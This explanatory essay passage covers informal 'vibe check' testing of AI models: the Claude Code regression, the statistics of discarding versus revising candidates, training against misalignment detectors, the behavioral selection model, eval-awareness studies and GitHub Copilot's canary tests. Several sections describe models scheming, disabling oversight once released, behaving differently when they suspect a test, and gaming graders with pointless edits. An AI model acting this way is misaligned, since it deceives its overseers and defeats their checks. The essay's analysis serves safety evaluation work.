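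Part of the explanation is that employees used different builds from the public, as InfoQ (2026) reports. Two unrelated experiments also made the memory bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the software displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, engineers missed it even when they tested external builds, and it took them more than a week to find the cause.

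The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic believes it made customers reach their usage limits faster, which an employee without such a limit would have had no reason to notice.

The instruction to be brief, by contrast, may have had too small an effect for any one person to notice. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. If this meant that the model completed 77% of tasks instead of 80%, someone would need to record about 2,900 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 20 tasks a day, this would take one person more than a year of workdays. Two hundred employees could do it in under two workdays, but only if they recorded whether each task succeeded instead of reporting how the model felt to use.

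Customers' impressions were noisy too. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The most useful reports contained specific examples that engineers could reproduce. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, the analysis showed that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's report does not confirm every claim in the analysis, but the symptoms described in the two match closely.

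These faults show how easily staff could choose the wrong candidate, although none came from a training recipe, so they aren't evidence that staff did. If employees try a candidate with more reasoning, different instructions or newer software than customers will get, their preference may not apply to the product that ships. For example, the candidate they prefer when it has unlimited time to think could be the worse choice at the default setting.

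Anthropic has promised to have a larger share of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code. It also promised to release risky changes more gradually and run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt. Using the public build should expose faults that don't appear in internal versions, but an employee who never left a session idle for an hour would still have missed the memory bug.

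## What happens when a failed vibe check sends a recipe back for revision

When testers notice something wrong with a candidate, the developer can discard it and try another, or revise the recipe and retrain until the testers are satisfied. The developer can also turn the complaint into an automated test or a reward signal, which will affect later models as well. These responses can leave quite different numbers of faulty models in use, even if the testers are equally good in every case.

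### Discarding and revising

In the earlier veto calculation, the testers objected to 60 of 100 faulty candidates and mistakenly objected to 90 of 900 sound ones. If the developer discards those 150 and replaces them with candidates from the same process, checked the same way, 4.7% of the approved candidates will be faulty.

Suppose the developer instead revises all 150 until the testers approve of them. The 90 sound candidates stay sound. Revision fixes 30 of the 60 faulty ones, but in the other 30 it only hides the fault from the testers. Together with the 40 faulty candidates that the testers missed the first time, this leaves 70 faulty candidates among the 1,000 approved.

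| Response to an objection | Approved candidates | Faulty among them | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no check) | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Revise until testers approve | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| Discard and draw afresh | 850 of every 1,000 drawn | 40 | 4.7% |

Revising can also be better. If it cured every fault that testers noticed, only the 40 faulty candidates they missed would remain, or 4%. Discarding leaves a slightly higher share of faulty candidates because it also removes 90 sound ones. With these figures, revising is better if it cures more than about 88% of the faults that testers notice. Neither option clearly takes less work, since discarding means training about 176 extra candidates to end up with 1,000, while revising means at least 150 rounds of rework.

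Of the 150 revised candidates, 30 (20%) are still faulty, compared with 4.7% of those that passed the first time. The testers approve both groups, so a company that records only the final verdict cannot tell which candidates failed at first and are therefore more likely to be faulty.

More rounds of revision don't necessarily help. Suppose each attempt cures 10% of the visible faults, hides 30% and leaves the rest visible, and the team keeps revising until the testers are satisfied. By then it has cured a quarter of these faults and hidden the rest, however many rounds it took. About 8.5% of the approved candidates are then faulty, which is not much better than having no check.

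A team is more likely to fix a fault if it knows the cause. Hugging Face could repair SmolLM3's training data once it had found the bug that made the model ignore system messages. A team that knows only that a candidate feels off may keep changing the recipe until the feeling goes away, without finding out why it did.

### Training against a test

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 blog post, makes a similar argument about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what its developers intended. In its example, a developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass the test.

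If the developer saves the test for the end and discards every model that fails, half of the models that pass will be aligned. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, the post estimates that only about 10% of the resulting models would be aligned, the same as without a test, because training would mostly make the small changes that turn a detectably misaligned model into an undetectably misaligned one. The post acknowledges that this estimate is a judgement about how training would go and does not follow from the setup.

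The post compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first passer-by looks up the translation. Bob uses the same test, but his winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

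Revising a recipe falls somewhere between these methods. The team uses the testers' complaint to choose its next attempt, but the complaint doesn't directly adjust the weights. The post concedes that ordinary validation works this way too, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. They can therefore overfit to the test, though in practice this is much less of a problem than in training.

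Discarding models that fail also has limits. If 1% of models were aligned, and aligned models were twice as likely to pass, only about 2% of the models that passed would be aligned. One commenter objects that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, which is a serious problem for a developer choosing among candidates from similar recipes. If all five finalists flatter users because they share a badly weighted reward signal, a replacement from the same recipe will probably flatter them too, so the developer has to change the recipe.

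*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, questions the sharp line between training and testing. Nearly everything in a training objective already has some connection with alignment, so developers are always training on imperfect measures of it. The reply recommends training on some measures and reserving others, because this choice affects how well developers can measure the result and how much retraining costs. A developer can therefore safely act on a complaint from a vibe check as long as there is still another way to notice the fault.

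### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model, a theory from AI safety research, describes how such pressures may affect an AI internally. It treats the AI's behaviour as the product of many patterns, internal computations that make some actions more likely. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward, so those that produce approved behaviour gain influence.

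Suppose a coding model earns reward for passing tests, and some of the tests contain mistakes. A pattern that favours whatever passes will earn more reward than one that favours correct code, because it also satisfies the mistaken tests. The theory's summary is that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". Praise from developers is one such correlate, since a model they praise is more likely to be released.

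Several kinds of motivation could therefore lead to the same approved behaviour. A model might be trying to earn reward or to get itself released. It might behave well because it has a long-term aim of its own that it can pursue only after release, which researchers call scheming. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow habits, such as complimenting users and writing code to fit the tests, that together happen to score well. In this theory, "motivation" is a way of predicting behaviour and need not involve anything like a human desire.

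The three kinds of model could behave very differently after release. A scheming model might try to disable oversight once it had the chance, while a model with a patchwork of habits might behave much as it did in training. Testers who see only good behaviour can't tell which kind they have.

In the simplest version of the theory, a company trains a model and then releases it, but the theory also covers developers who test the result and try again. A vibe check is useful in that case because testers look for different things from those that training rewards. For example, a habit of flattering users may earn reward in training but put off the testers. A pattern has to pass both training and testing to survive, which is harder when the two select for different behaviour.

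Repeated revision can weaken this protection. If the team keeps adding training data that resembles the testers' conversations, the model may learn to behave well specifically in those conversations. A scheming model would be worse, because it would have a reason to satisfy the testers from the start. Discarding every candidate that fails would then favour schemers that testers can't recognise.

The theory leaves out a good deal. Its proponents later stressed that a capable model might change its aims by reflecting on them, which could matter more than selection. Models that share memories or keep learning could also change after release. Selection can only strengthen behaviour that occurs during training, so current models often stay close to what they learned in pre-training and never discover some of the tricks that would earn more reward. One critic points out that developers also shape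 models with written descriptions of the character they want, which is hard to fit into a theory based on rewarded behaviour. The proponents reply that this is also selection, through a more complicated mechanism.

Revising a recipe until testers are happy carries a risk even if the argument about scheming is wrong, because the process strengthens whatever pleases testers, including habits that please them for the wrong reasons.

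### When the model suspects a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. If that changes their behaviour, testers may be judging something that users will never see.

The change can make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made good decisions less often in tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised success rates substantially when the stated purpose was correct and lowered them substantially when it was wrong.

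A tester who stages a strange situation may object to a fault that rarely occurs in real work, and the team may then revise a sound recipe. Signs of a test can also make a model behave better. In a very tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that one new model cheated less when its instructions mentioned a benchmark.

A model is probably less likely to suspect a test when it is given ordinary work. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave 444 harmful or adversarial requests to checkpoints from different stages of training and counted how often the model mentioned a possible test in its written reasoning. It did so least often with the most realistic set of requests, which came with more context. An employee's real task has even more context and isn't a test in the usual sense.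 But Bharadwaj and Kirk did not study office work, and an unreleased model inside its developer's systems might find other clues that it is being tested.

The same experiment shows how this suspicion can grow during training. At the end of pre-training, about 1.2% of OLMo 3's chains of reasoning mentioned a test. Training on worked examples raised the rate, training on preferred answers sharply lowered it, and reinforcement learning then raised it by about half on average. The worked examples were written by DeepSeek-R1, another developer's model, which expressed the same suspicion in 21% of its answers to a sample of safety requests, so OLMo 3 seems to have partly inherited the habit from it.

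### OpenAI's promise to let impressions block a launch

In May 2025, a few days after it began withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let qualitative signals block a launch. It also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, weighing both impressions and measurements. It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, as it already did in red teaming. It would also describe known limitations in its release notes, even for small updates.

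The company also responded to the complaint by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. This was sensible, since it now understood the fault. The tests can run on every candidate, but they don't make up for ignoring the next vague complaint, which will probably be about something else.

OpenAI has since paused access to a model at least once after staff use exposed failures. That decision concerned internal use, so it is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI would treat a tester's doubts just before a public launch.

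OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes a more formal system that includes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of models during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring and simulation can cover far more conversations than a team of testers can, but someone still has to decide what to look for. In April 2025, the launch tests did not include flattery.

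### Turning impressions into measurements

Researchers have tried to make vibe checks more systematic. Dunlap and colleagues introduced an early example, VibeCheck, in 2024. According to Itzhak and colleagues, it measures qualitative differences between models, such as style, for users as a whole rather than for individual users. Vibe Checker, a separate system from 2025, adds instructions to coding tasks and uses a program to verify whether the model followed them. This makes the results easy to reproduce but excludes anything a program can't check, such as whether an explanation is pleasant to read.

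Itzhak and colleagues automated more of the process in their simulation of different users. Before any rewriting or judging, a language model turns a short description of a user into a profile of what that user asks for and values. Each judging model then compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order, to reduce the effect of position. The judging models agreed with one another about 78% of the time.

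There is demand for such tools, since 83% of the people in their survey were interested in making vibe-testing more structured or automated. But each simulated test is a single question and answer, so the simulated user can't ask about a surprising reply as a human tester can, even though such replies are often where the useful information is.

### The canary test for GitHub Copilot

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) gives the fullest account of how complaints changed a training recipe. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it while they type. Two early candidates did well enough on four benchmarks and in A/B tests, but staff who used them found that the candidates made suggestions too often, duplicated code and put new lines in the wrong place.

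The model sometimes suggested the right line in slightly the wrong place. If a programmer had added a password field after the email field in one part of a program, the model would correctly suggest adding it in other parts, but might put it before the email field or one field too late. The benchmarks and A/B tests had not caught this.

The team responded by building a canary test, a set of 19 cases, including some with misplaced lines, meant to give early warning of known failures. For each case, a language model compares the candidate's answer with good and bad reference answers and marks it pass or fail. The team ran the test on a checkpoint from every 100 training steps. If step 400 did well, they might test every tenth step between 350 and 450. Promising checkpoints went on to larger benchmarks, then to staff and finally to A/B tests.

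People could not have done this first stage by hand, because the first version of the model took 173 reinforcement learning runs, each with many checkpoints. With a written test, all of them get the same questions, and the results don't depend on a tester staying attentive.

The team also changed the training in response to the same complaint. They collected 355 examples of misplaced lines, had a language model correct them, and repeated each one five times in the reinforcement learning data. They added a second automated grader that checked only for this fault and gave a reward of zero to any answer that had it. Because they introduced these changes together, nobody can tell how much each one helped.

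The model passed 13 of the canary test's 19 cases before reinforcement learning, 18 after the first stage and all 19 after the second, which included the new grader and examples. The perfect score did not mean that the fault had gone, since the share of answers that passed the placement grader during training rose only from 73.2% to 76.9% over the second stage. Those figures probably make the model look worse than it would in normal use, because the training data contained extra examples of this fault.

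The team warns that the scores are not independent evidence of quality, because it used them to choose the checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a 90% chance of passing any given case. If all the results were independent, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one checkpoint got a perfect score by luck. The real scores are probably more reliable than this example suggests, since high scores came in runs of neighbouring checkpoints, but luck probably still contributed to them.

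Canary scores also had almost no correlation with how much suggested code programmers kept (about 0.1 across nine A/B experiments), though nine experiments are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. The test is meant to detect 19 specific failures rather than predict average use, and the team recommends it only for screening out known faults.

Staff could still overrule the test. Every checkpoint evaluated for the model's second version failed a case about duplicated code. After trying the model themselves, the team judged that the fault had limited impact and accepted it in return for better code completion. Strictly applying the test would have blocked the release, but the exception relied on the same kind of informal judgement that the test was meant to make more reliable.

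Some complaints did not require a new recipe. When the team stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again in another form, programmers dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions, even though the model was the same. A tester who finds a candidate intrusive may therefore be reacting to the editor, in which case changing the editor would be cheaper than retraining the model.

### Model judges in place of people

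The Copilot team used a general-purpose language model as a judge to filter training data, award much of the reward in reinforcement learning and score some of the benchmarks. This keeps the standard consistent and lets the team apply it to far more answers than people could read. But a candidate that learns to exploit the judge's mistakes can do well in both training and testing.

The team read the model's outputs and found that the main grader, which had 14 criteria for a good suggestion, did not reliably catch misplaced lines. They used a separate grader to check for them because they suspected that a longer list of criteria would make the main grader worse at applying the others.

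Requiring a judge's approval also failed to prevent a simpler kind of gaming. The team wanted the model to suggest several related edits at once, so it tried a bonus for answers that had more than one edit and a quality score of at least 0.7 from the judge. Models learned to add pointless edits such as trivial comments, and the team dropped the bonus. Nine candidates trained with the bonus made slightly more edits than nine trained without it (a median of 1.41 against 1.33), but the judge estimated that programmers would accept a smaller share of them (30.7% against 34.4%). The two groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

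Developers can correct a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's actual choices. The Copilot team repeatedly adjusted its main judge's instructions to match records of suggestions that programmers had accepted or rejected, and after 24 rounds the judge made somewhat fewer errors on those records. But the team also used the same records in one of its benchmarks, so good results on that benchmark are weaker evidence than they seem. Measures that don't involve the judge are more convincing. On one set of single-line coding problems, scored by running the code, the model's score rose from 79.6% before reinforcement learning to 92.0% after it.

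A developer could keep some human judgement independent in a similar way. If testers find 20 prompts that make a candidate flatter them, they could show the training team ten and save the other ten to test the revised version. People who have not heard the complaint could also try the revised version freely, in case the fault has taken another form. The saved prompts would gradually become less useful if the team kept revising until the model passed them, so the testers would have to keep finding new ones.
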